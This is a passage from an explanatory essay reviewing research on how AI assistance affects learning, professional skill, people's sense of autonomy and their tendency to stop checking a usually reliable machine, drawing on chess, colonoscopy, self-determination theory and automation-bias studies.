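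AI can also write help for learners without being available to do the work for them. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors or no hints. Only the people given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given no hints, though the difference in learning between the ChatGPT and human tutor groups could have been due to chance.

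Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments. The average effect on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. GPT Base produced a loss of 0.19, while a tutor based on the course textbook produced a gain of 0.34. Classroom practice with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance produced gains of 0.21 to 0.26, though it is hard to separate the chatbot's contribution from the teacher's. Losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from designs that made it a coach. Because the products differ so much, the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular assistant, but it is evidence against the view that AI help usually damages learning.

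### Help on demand and help timed by the system

A coach still has to decide when to help, or let the learner decide. The main evidence on this question for AI is a 12-week trial by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. More than 200 chess club members trained on an app that alerted them whenever they reached a position with an important opportunity, but didn't show them the move. If a player missed the move, the app revealed and explained it afterwards. One randomly chosen group also had a button that showed the best move at any time.

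INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that by the end of training, players without on-demand AI help had improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. The gap remained in tests weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. Players with the AI help used it about 5 times a game in the first week and 11 times in the last. They also played 24% fewer training games, and many found games less satisfying when they used it.

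The loss came from asking for help in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Showing a player a move that was obvious or far beyond them made little difference. Beginners and advanced players both learned less, which is a little surprising because experts often do well with less guidance. Being able to manage without help doesn't seem to stop people from asking for it. Players who had spent more hours on chess before the trial lost less, but even they would have learned more without the button.

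The groups differed in more than timing, so the trial doesn't prove that software should decide when people get help. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, an overview of the app, both groups got the same alerts, so the button added a new kind of help, the answer itself, as well as control over when to get it. A button that gave only hints might have done much less harm. That would fit the algebra experiment by Razzaq and Heffernan, in which students learned more from hints they asked for than from hints after every error. The trial also had no group that trained without AI, so players with the button may still have learned more than they would have alone.

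The players knew how the button affected them. One told the researchers that using it wouldn't win games against people later. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a junior researcher for whom resisting temptation takes effort. In the model, AI can make the researcher worse off even if they never use it, whereas economists usually assume that an extra option can't hurt someone because they can ignore it. AI can also push the researcher towards an easy project that teaches them less, though under some conditions it leads them to gain more skill. If the model is roughly right, a chess player could sensibly ask for an app without the button.

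People may also ask AI for help at the wrong moments. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* (Riedl and Bogert) studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform and found that they were far more likely to seek AI feedback after doing well than after doing badly. Feedback on failures improved their later play, while feedback on successes made it worse.

An assistant that offers help first could reach people who never ask for it. *Should AI Ask First* (2026), by Otmani, Bodonhelyi and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, describes an experiment in which 81 people watched a 14-minute video on Bayes' theorem. Some had an AI mentor that waited for questions. Others had one that started short conversations at natural breaks, such as the start of a chapter, unless they had just been talking to it. Of the people whose mentor waited, 32% never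 used it, compared with 8% of those whose mentor spoke first. The people whose mentor spoke first also exchanged more than three times as many messages with it and attempted more answers. But their test scores didn't improve significantly more from before the video to after it, and they felt less in control. With 81 people and one video, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain. Still, it suggests that developers shouldn't treat longer conversations as evidence of learning.

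Jin and colleagues used HelpCoach to coach people in how to ask for help. Participants gained 1.9 points on a knowledge test, compared with 1.2 in the comparison condition, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant said that if they'd had ChatGPT instead, they would have pasted in all the code and copied the reply. The Help Tutor for geometry had a similar result, with better help-seeking but no clear gain in learning.

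A middle course is to let people decide in advance when the software should step in. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved sliding-block puzzles. They could press a button for help or set a timer so that the AI would make a few moves for them if they stayed idle for, say, ten seconds. They did about equally well both ways but thought better of the AI when they had used the timer. The experiment had no unassisted test afterwards, so it isn't clear whether one arrangement teaches more than the other. The chess players might have found it easier to keep a rule they had chosen before the game than a resolution not to press the button.

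### Do professionals lose skills they already have?

The trials so far mostly concern people who are learning or practising. Experienced professionals might lose skills they already have by leaving part of the work to a machine. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the large bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the same video and draw a box around possible polyps.

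*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI in colonoscopies. The study counted only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. This is a large drop in a measure that predicts patients' later risk of cancer.

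However, nobody assigned patients or periods at random. The mix of patients may have changed with the season, or because of the software. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate in the remaining procedures would fall even if the doctors were just as skilled.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was no different from the first. The six experienced doctors'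 rate went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then to 27.2%, changes that could all be due to chance.

The two studies don't quite contradict each other, because Budzyń and colleagues measured unassisted work while the doctors were still using AI for other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The software didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so another possibility is that they never came to rely on it and had little to lose without it.

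The Norwegian trial can't rule out a small loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure, 0.69, lies outside that range, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway. The trial also has little data on three of the less experienced doctors, who each did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

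Two other studies are more encouraging. Okumura and colleagues, whose work Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that unassisted detection didn't decline over three years of AI use, although doctors may improve over that time anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better on later quality measures than those trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors. The evidence as a whole is reason enough for hospitals to monitor unassisted detection, but it doesn't establish that AI erodes the skill.

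### When does an unassisted score matter?

Many of these results come from a single session and a test right after it. Liu and colleagues measured what people did within minutes of losing the assistant, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts hours or days. It could be a brief adjustment, or it could build up over years of daily use. Immediate tests may also understate the value of working alone, if struggling with a problem prepares people to learn from a later explanation, as in productive failure. The trials with delayed tests are more informative, but their findings differ. Results were better after a week at Middlebury and worse after 45 days in Barcaui's trial, and the gap between the chess players persisted.

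People in online trials may also use AI when they are told not to. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their trial on one platform, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. They then moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues recruited online and asked people not to use AI on the test. If some used it anyway, the true difference between the groups could be larger or smaller than the one in the table.

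A more basic objection is that how people perform on a test without AI matters only if they will have to work without it or supervise it. If capable assistants are nearly always available, a lower score without one may matter as little as forgetting how to navigate by the stars matters to someone with GPS.

Liu and colleagues reply that some skills are steps towards others, so a child who never understands fractions can't go on to algebra. This is a good reason to protect children's practice, but Liu and colleagues tested adults, most of whom had presumably learned fractions years before. A loss of persistence would be more serious, because it could affect people's work on anything, with or without AI. So far they have measured it only on a few more problems of the same kind, so their experiments don't show whether someone who skips a fraction problem after using AI would also give up sooner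 on a difficult letter or a broken tap.

Shen and Tamkin answer that people need coding skills to supervise AI. Their quiz tested debugging, code reading and concepts, which people need to judge what an assistant has written. It deliberately left out code writing, because an assistant can easily handle syntax. The AI group fell furthest behind the others on debugging, which is a real concern wherever a person is responsible for catching the assistant's mistakes. But a working programmer would have AI tools while checking the code, and the quiz didn't allow any. A more realistic test would give people faulty AI-written code and their usual tools, and count how many faults they found. It would also have to allow for people's tendency to check less when a machine is usually right.

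The objection doesn't apply to the student with an exam coming, or to a doctor who does some colonoscopies with AI and some without. It is much stronger for the office worker, but it would weaken if the regression became a monthly report under their name and nobody else in the office could tell when the figures were wrong.

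## When does guidance undermine a person's sense of choice?

An unassisted test measures what people can do, but guidance can also affect how willingly they do it. There were hints of this in the trials of AI assistance. Many of the chess players found games less satisfying when they used the button that showed the best move, and people felt less in control when an AI mentor started the conversations. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from experiments that began in the 1970s, is one account of when guidance has this effect.

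### Acting for one's own reasons

Deci and Ryan (2000) argue in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* that everyone has three basic psychological needs. Competence is the need to be effective, relatedness is the need to care for others and be cared for in return, and autonomy is the need to act from reasons one accepts as one's own. Deci and Ryan call these needs because they expect anyone who lacks them to do worse, including people who say they don't value them.

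Autonomy in this sense differs from independence, which means doing without help. An autonomous person may well choose to rely on help, as the office worker does when handing over the broken script because only the figures matter. Someone who works alone until midnight out of guilt may not be acting autonomously.

People can follow advice autonomously. Deci and Ryan (1987), in *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, give the example of someone who follows a therapist's suggestion out of deference to the therapist's authority. That person acts intentionally, but not autonomously until they see the suggestion as their own solution. Similarly, if an assistant advises two people to leave their jobs, one might leave because its reasons convinced them and the other because it told them to.

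Many worthwhile activities aren't enjoyable, so the theory also has to explain how people come to accept reasons that someone else first gave them. Deci and Ryan call this internalisation and distinguish several degrees of it. The table applies these degrees to the student with the regression exam.

| Type of motivation | Why the student studies regression |
|---|---|
| External | They will lose their place on the course if they fail |
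| Introjected | They would be ashamed to fail |
| Identified | They want to be able to judge research in their field |
| Integrated | Judging evidence carefully is part of the kind of doctor they want to be |
| Intrinsic | They find it interesting |

The first two types count as controlled and the other three as autonomous. Introjection is easy to miss because the pressure comes from inside the person. In a 1989 study by Ryan and Connell, schoolchildren with introjected or identified reasons tended to say they tried hard. But those with introjected reasons tended to be more anxious and to cope poorly after failure, while those with identified reasons tended to enjoy school more and cope better. So an assistant that shames a student into revising might get them to work as many hours as one that convinces them revising is worthwhile, but leave them more anxious and less able to cope with failure.

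### Informational and controlling guidance

An early part of the theory, cognitive evaluation theory, deals with how outside events affect people's interest in an activity. An event is informational if it supports people's sense of competence and leaves them feeling free, and controlling if it pressures them towards a particular outcome. Gagne and Deci (2005) explain in *Self-determination theory and work motivation* that rewards, deadlines and surveillance tend to be controlling, while a choice about how to do a task tends to support autonomy. The claim about rewards is the most disputed, but Deci and Ryan cite a meta-analysis of 128 studies in which tangible rewards that people had to earn reduced their interest in the activity.

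The effect depends on how the person understands the event, so a few words can change it. In one experiment, college students solved puzzles for a $3 reward. The experimenters told some students they would get the reward if they performed well, and told others the same thing but added "as you should". They then praised both groups, again using "should" only with the second group. Afterwards, the students who had heard "should" were less interested in the puzzles.

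According to Deci and Ryan, praise increases interest only when people feel responsible for the good performance. An assistant that fixes a student's script and then congratulates them on it probably does little for their sense of competence.

Pressure on a teacher can make their guidance controlling. In a 1982 experiment, Deci and colleagues asked participants to teach others to solve spatial puzzles, and told some of the teachers that they were responsible for getting their students up to a high standard. These teachers talked about three times as much as the others, said "should" and "must" more often, and gave away solutions, while the others gave hints but seldom solutions. The pressured teachers' students assembled twice as many puzzles as the other students, but solved only a fifth as many on their own.

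This resembles the Turkish mathematics trial, in which unrestricted AI help raised practice grades and lowered exam grades. But the pressured teachers changed both their tone and how much they gave away, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. It does suggest that a demand for results can cause both. Reeve (2009) likewise attributes much controlling teaching to pressure, including school administrators' demands and students' passivity. A developer who rewards an assistant for how much its users get done may create a similar incentive.

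### Structure is not control

An assistant doesn't necessarily need to avoid giving instructions for fear of undermining a person's sense of choice. Teachers have a similar fear. Cheon, Reeve and Vansteenkiste (2020) describe teachers' worry that supporting autonomy could make them permissive and that providing structure could make them controlling.

Structure and control are different. Structure is clear information about what to do and how to succeed, such as explicit directions, a plan or specific feedback. Its opposite is chaos. Control is pressure to think, feel or behave in a certain way. A teacher can give step-by-step directions without pressuring students. A teacher who gives no directions can still pressure them by saying they ought to know what to do.

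In a 1984 experiment by Koestner and colleagues, six- and seven-year-olds painted pictures under rules about neatness. When the adult avoided controlling language and acknowledged that the children might not want to be neat, they stayed as interested in painting as children with no rules. Children given the same limits in a controlling way lost interest, and judges rated their paintings as less creative.

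Jang, Reeve and Deci, in *Engaging Students in Learning Activities*, looked for the same distinction in 133 American high school classrooms. Trained observers scored each teacher from 1 to 7 on autonomy support (including whether their language was pressuring or informative) and on structure (including whether their directions were clear). Teachers who provided more structure also tended to support autonomy more (a correlation of 0.60). Both predicted, about equally well, how engaged the students looked. The researchers found no sign that a moderate level of structure worked best.

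The study is good evidence that structure and autonomy support can go together, but weaker evidence that they cause engagement. Nobody assigned teachers to a style, and an engaged class may make it easier to be a supportive teacher. The same observers scored both the teachers and the students, so a good overall impression of a lesson could have raised every score. When students rated their own engagement, only autonomy support predicted their ratings in an analysis that also included structure.

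*Blending Teacher Autonomy Support and Provision of Structure in the Classroom* (Patzak and Zhang, 2025) combined 94 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between autonomy support and structure. Some of this correlation may come from overlapping definitions. For example, giving reasons usually counts as autonomy support, but one of the studies counted it as structure.

Structure can still become controlling when people don't need it. Jang and colleagues give the example of a teacher who keeps repeating instructions that everyone already understands. By the same reasoning, an assistant is controlling if it insists on giving hints when the office worker has asked for a repaired script, even though hints equip people. Whether help is controlling therefore doesn't depend on whether it directs or equips.

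### One recommendation in two forms

Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, studied how people come to accept an activity that is important but uninteresting. They varied whether participants got a meaningful reason for the activity, whether the experimenter acknowledged that it wasn't interesting, and whether the wording emphasised choice or control. In a free period afterwards, participants could continue the activity or do something else.

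Each of the three supports led people to do more of the activity, and to value and enjoy it more. Deci and Ryan later added that people seemed to continue for different reasons depending on how many supports they had. Among people with two or three, those who did more of the activity also felt freer and enjoyed it more. Among people with one or none, those who did more felt less free and enjoyed it less, which suggests that they continued out of guilt or obligation.

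The same three supports can go into a recommendation about a job. Suppose someone has asked whether to resign, and has mentioned that their savings would last three months. A controlling reply might be:

> You should have dealt with this months ago. You need to stay until you have another offer, and you must start applying tonight. Anyone responsible would do the same.

An autonomy-supportive reply could make the same recommendation:

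> I'd stay until you have another offer, because your savings would last only three months. Applying for jobs after the kind of days you describe will be tiring, and it makes sense that you'd rather just go. If getting out matters more to you than the financial risk, leaving now could be the better choice.

The second reply recommends staying as clearly as the first, but it also gives a reason the person can check, acknowledges how they feel and explains what would change the recommendation. The reason also concerns their own savings. Vansteenkiste, Haerens and Reeve (2018) propose that reasons help people internalise a task when they make it seem personally relevant. That relevance depends on the context as well as the reason. Removing the word "must" from the first reply would achieve much less, because it would leave the accusation and the appeal to what responsible people do.

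The experiment is difficult to apply to this case, though. The experimenters had chosen the activity, and their supportive wording led people to do more of it. The same wording could help someone accept bad advice as their own. If the assistant has misjudged how much of their present job the person can stand, the supportive reply may do more harm than the rude one, which they might ignore. Explaining what would change the recommendation offers some protection, because it gives the person grounds to reject it.

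### Do people feel less free when they use AI?

The clearest experiment on this question used a system that restricts people's options. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as a low battery or strong wind. The screen always showed six possible actions, but for some groups the AI greyed out the ones it didn't recommend. Depending on their group, people could choose from one, two, four or all six actions, always including the correct one.

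People with only one option made more accurate decisions, which was almost inevitable, but they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people with two or more options. Both differences grew over the ten emergencies. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately. Understanding the task better may have made people both decide more accurately and feel more in charge, so this doesn't establish that feeling autonomous improved their decisions.

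An ordinary chatbot doesn't grey out anyone's options, so its recommendations probably have a smaller effect. A study by De Vreede and colleagues, which Faas and colleagues discuss, tested something closer to an ordinary chatbot. People whose AI support was always visible performed better but felt less autonomous than people who decided each time whether to reveal it. Lost autonomy can also damage the work. Strich and colleagues studied loan officers whose main job had become entering applicants' details into an AI system and passing on its decision. The officers began to manipulate the details to influence the decision.

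There is less evidence about language models, and much of it concerns how people feel about being helped by a machine. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 programming students two tutoring sessions by text. The students believed one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same person wrote the replies in both sessions. Median ratings of autonomy support, relatedness and enjoyment were higher for the "human" tutor, though none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

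In interviews, students often doubted that an AI could really care about them, and some found its praise artificial. But the human tutor made some students anxious about making mistakes or asking too many questions. A machine may therefore put less pressure on people who worry about being judged, even when it uses the same words as a human. The experiment had 27 students, so it could easily have missed a real difference in how autonomous they felt.

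*Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) reports that students who had used real chatbots felt the most relief from feeling incompetent, a moderate improvement in autonomy and the least improvement in relatedness. This is plausible, since a working answer can make someone feel capable within seconds. Even unrequested help may be welcome if it comes at the right moment. In an experiment with 32 people, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (*Sensing What Surveys Miss*, 2026) found that people rated a language model's help as more dependable and benevolent when bodily signals of difficulty determined its timing.

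*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) compares four language models as advisers to seven simulated help-seekers. Another language model rated them on TENS-Life, a scale from 1 to 7 that measures how far a technology supports or frustrates each need. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored best on autonomy and relatedness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on support for competence. But no real person was advised or asked how they felt, so these scores are one model's judgment of the conversations. They might help spot controlling language, but they can't show that anyone would feel more autonomous.

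### What questionnaires can miss

Researchers usually measure these needs with questionnaires. In the Teacher as Social Context Questionnaire, one of the most common in Patzak and Zhang's review, students rate statements such as "My teacher listens to my ideas" from 1 to 5. In the Situations in School Questionnaire, respondents read about 15 classroom situations and rate how well a supportive, structured, controlling or chaotic response fits the teacher.

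Whether autonomy support and structure go together can depend on who describes the teaching. In a study by Hornstra and colleagues, the correlation between them was 0.68 when students described it and −0.43 when teachers did. If people in the same classrooms can disagree this much, a developer shouldn't assume that an assistant designed to be supportive will feel supportive to its users.

People can also be wrong about their own competence. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of people who discuss personal problems with language models, warns that their sense of being more capable may be temporary or misleading. Testing someone without the assistant would reveal this mistake for a skill like regression, but no equally simple test shows whether a decision was really someone's own.

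Being controlled may change how much choice people want. In a 1982 experiment by Haddad, 10- and 11-year-olds solved anagrams and received praise in either controlling or neutral language. Those who heard controlling praise then wanted to choose fewer of the next anagrams themselves, though this was mainly true of the girls. If adults react similarly, someone who tells an assistant "just decide for me" may have a settled preference, or may have got used to other people deciding.

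### Does everyone want to choose?

A well-known objection to the theory is that some people are more motivated when someone else chooses for them. Iyengar and Lepper (1999), in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, compared Anglo American and Asian American children. The Anglo American children were less motivated when anyone else chose for them, while the Asian American children were most motivated when a trusted authority figure or peer chose. *To increase engagement, offer less* describes one of the experiments, in which the children were seven to nine years old and the Asian American children were most motivated by a puzzle their mother had chosen.

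Deci and Ryan's definition allows for a reply, because it distinguishes making a selection from acting autonomously. A child who trusts their mother may take her choice as a good reason and work on the puzzle willingly. The reply is reasonable, but it can make the theory hard to disprove if researchers call every motivated child autonomous after the fact. To avoid this, they would have to measure willingness separately from motivation.

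The wider evidence on culture is mixed. Patzak and Zhang cite research in which people in collectivist cultures valued autonomy support less, but also a meta-analysis in which culture made no difference to the link between autonomy support and satisfied needs. For an AI assistant, trust probably matters more. A mother knows her child and cares about the child's interests, and these experiments don't show that people would respond the same way to a choice made by software. An assistant also shouldn't guess from someone's background that they want it to choose, when it could ask them.

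The average benefit of choice is modest. Erika Patall and colleagues pooled 41 studies in 2008 and found that choice increased intrinsic motivation by about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect was larger for children than for adults, and was strongest when people made two to four choices in a row. Longer menus may not help, since experiments conflict on whether too many options put people off. So an assistant has little reason to make the office worker choose between five ways of recoding a column.

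### Feeling free with little control

Patall and colleagues also found that choices irrelevant to the task, such as which colour of pen to use, increased motivation more than choices about the task itself. This is a more serious problem for using the theory in design, because it suggests that people can feel autonomous while someone else controls everything important. In Hidden Brain's *The Choices Before Us*, Iyengar says that nursing home residents benefited from trivial choices, such as which night to watch a film, and that high ceilings in a restaurant can give people an "illusion of freedom". An assistant could produce a similar illusion by asking whether someone wants a warm or a formal resignation letter before they have decided to resign.

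Deci and Ryan interpret the nursing home study differently. They point out that the residents also took part in a meeting about taking more responsibility for themselves, and were still doing better 18 months later. In another study, by Schulz, residents could control when volunteers visited, but nobody encouraged them to take more initiative in general. The residents benefited at first, then declined after the visits stopped. Deci and Ryan conclude that a feeling of control isn't enough for lasting benefits. However, the loss of the visitors could explain the decline just as well.

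Influence that people don't notice is harder still to measure. In *Self++*, a design proposal for AI in virtual and augmented reality, Piumsomboon (2026) draws on philosophers who describe manipulation as hidden influence that people can't easily become aware of. Someone who leaves a job without noticing that the assistant slanted its list of the job's drawbacks may honestly report that they chose freely. Piumsomboon proposes making the system's influence visible and letting people contest or reverse what it does. This would help more with a slanted list than with an option the assistant never mentioned. To find out whether the decision was autonomous in Deci and Ryan's sense, someone would have to show the person what the assistant had left out and ask whether they still accepted their reasons for leaving.

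## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

An assistant's slanted list of a job's drawbacks does less harm if the person checks it against what they know about the job. But people tend to check a machine less once they expect it to be right. Psychologists first studied this tendency in pilots and control-room operators, who spend much of their time watching automatic systems that rarely fail.

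Researchers use two overlapping terms for this problem. Automation complacency is the reduced checking itself. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence oneself, and it leads to errors of omission and commission. Suppose an assistant reviews an office worker's data and doesn't mention that March appears twice. If the worker misses the duplicate because the assistant didn't point it out, that is an error of omission. If the assistant wrongly advises deleting March altogether, and the worker does so with the original invoices open on the screen, that is an error of commission.

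### Why checking declines

In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 82% of these when the system's reliability kept switching between high and low, but about 33% when it stayed constant. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

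Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed such experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. High reliability tilts this competition toward the other tasks, because checking finds fewer errors. Suppose it takes a minute to check an answer properly. If the machine is right 90% of the time, a perfect checker finds an error every ten minutes on average. At 99%, that becomes every hundred minutes, while the other work piles up. And when the machine's reliability stays constant, nothing reminds the person to look again.

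Checking a reliable machine less often isn't necessarily a mistake. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that an operator is complacent only if they check less often than the machine's reliability warrants. Someone who checks at a sensible rate will still miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that instructions don't prevent automation bias. This makes sense if the cause is attention, because an expert's greater skill at recognising errors only helps when they look.

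Letting people see a machine fail during training helps somewhat to keep them checking it. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people ran a simulated control system with a program that diagnosed the system's faults. Those who had seen the program fail during training checked more of the evidence before accepting its diagnoses, but still not all of it.

### How much the machine does

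Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that a machine can take over four stages of a task. The table shows them for a hospital and for the failing regression script.

| Stage | In a hospital | With the script |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Alert staff to an abnormal reading | Point out that the district column holds names |
| Analysing information | Combine the symptoms into a diagnosis | Explain that the routine accepts only numbers |
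| Choosing an action | Recommend a treatment | Recommend recoding the column |
| Carrying out the action | Deliver the drug through an automatic pump | Edit the file and run it |

Each stage also has levels. When choosing an action, for example, a machine might list several options, pick one and wait for approval, or go ahead unless the person objects.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation was correlated with better performance while the machine worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). It was also correlated with poorer awareness of what was going on (−0.29).

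The tradeoff was strongest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The boundary is close to the one between equipping and directing. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who still choose their own actions stay more aware of the situation, which helps them when they have to take over.

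This is useful support for leaving some decisions to people who may have to manage without the machine, but it isn't strong evidence about AI assistants. The −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, and most participants in the 18 experiments were students. A breakdown is also obvious, unlike a language model's wrong answer, which looks much like a right one. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace, because they think complex systems behave in ways that simple ones don't reveal.

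Onnasch and colleagues also found no safe middle level of automation. Each increase seemed to add some risk, so designers have to decide how much they care about recovery from failures.

### Cognitive surrender

The best-known recent evidence on language models comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from deliberately handing over part of a task, as people do with a calculator.

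The three experiments included 1,372 people in total, counting a small online replication. Everyone answered seven questions that invite a quick wrong answer. In the most famous example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People given AI could consult GPT-4o on each question or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

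In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 people worked without AI and got 45.8% of the questions right. People with AI got 71.0% right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people without AI (77% against 65%), and those who had received more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident.

Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. The figure in the paper is 79.8%, but it covers only questions on which people had opened the chat, which they did about half the time. Out of all the questions with a wrong answer waiting, people opened the chat and followed it on about 42%. The rate also varied between experiments:

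| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2. No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2. Thirty seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3. No bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3. Bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

All these rates cover only questions on which people had opened the chat. Across the experiments, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers it gave them.

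Even this lower figure overstates how often the AI caused people to answer wrongly. People without AI got more than half the questions wrong, and the AI's wrong answer was the one people most naturally give. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents didn't surrender anything when the AI gave the same answer. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of that effect. Shaw and Nave also count every wrong answer people followed as surrender, although some people may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

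In the third experiment, which is the most informative about what can be done, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. They followed far fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The bonus and the feedback came together, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

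The AI in these experiments was wrong half the time, on questions that current models answer easily. People who had found chatbots reliable on such puzzles had good reason to expect a right answer. The result therefore tells us more about what happens when a trusted assistant is wrong, which most people who asked the AI didn't notice, than about how often errors occur in everyday use.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less exact. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. The number of incidents involving over-reliance rose as AI use spread. But these are only the failures that someone reported, so they can't show how often people rely on AI wrongly.

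### What counts as relying well?

Trust is a poor measure of how much people rely on an assistant, because it is an attitude. Someone who distrusts an assistant may still use its answer because they are short of time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore focuses on behaviour. Under the definition it adopts, people rely on an assistant appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. They over-rely when they follow incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice.

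How often people agree with the machine doesn't measure this either. Suppose an assistant gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 90, and two people each accept its advice 90 times. One rejects only the ten wrong answers and gets every case right. The other rejects ten right answers, accepts all ten wrong ones, and gets 80 cases right.

In many experiments, people instead answer a question, see the advice, and then answer again. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this design. The first is how often people switched to the advice when it was right and their first answer was wrong. The second is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

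A short calculation shows when checking is worthwhile. Suppose the advice is right 90% of the time. The person catches a share d of its errors and corrects them, and wrongly rejects a share f of its right answers. Their accuracy is:

0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × d

If a machine is right 90% of the time, someone who follows all its advice scores 90%. Someone who catches 30% of its errors but rejects 5% of its right answers scores only 88.5%, because in 100 cases they correct three errors and reject four or five right answers. Someone who catches 40% of the errors and rejects only 2% of the right answers scores 92.2%.

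Checking therefore raises accuracy only for people who can tell good advice from bad, and they have to be better at it when the advice is more accurate. If the advice is right 90% of the time, d has to be more than nine times f, and at 99% it has to be more than 99 times f.

| Advice is right | Always follow | Catch 30% of errors, reject 5% of right answers | Catch 40% of errors, reject 2% of right answers |
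|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 86.4% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 88.5% | 92.2% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 97.4% |

The same person, shown in the last column, improves the results of an assistant that is right 90% of the time but worsens the results of a more accurate one.

The people with a bonus and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers and 7.8% of the right ones. If they had rejected answers at the same rates from an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would have scored at most about 87%, less than the 90% they would have scored by accepting every answer. They might well have rejected less advice from a better assistant, but the calculation shows that scepticism only improves people's scores if they are good at telling wrong answers from right ones.

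In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

However, accuracy counts all errors equally, and some often do more harm than others. The weaker checker in the example catches three wrong answers but rejects four and a half right ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, checking is still worthwhile, leaving aside the time it takes. In a cancer screen, a missed tumour may do far more harm than an unnecessary second look.

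### Making people think first

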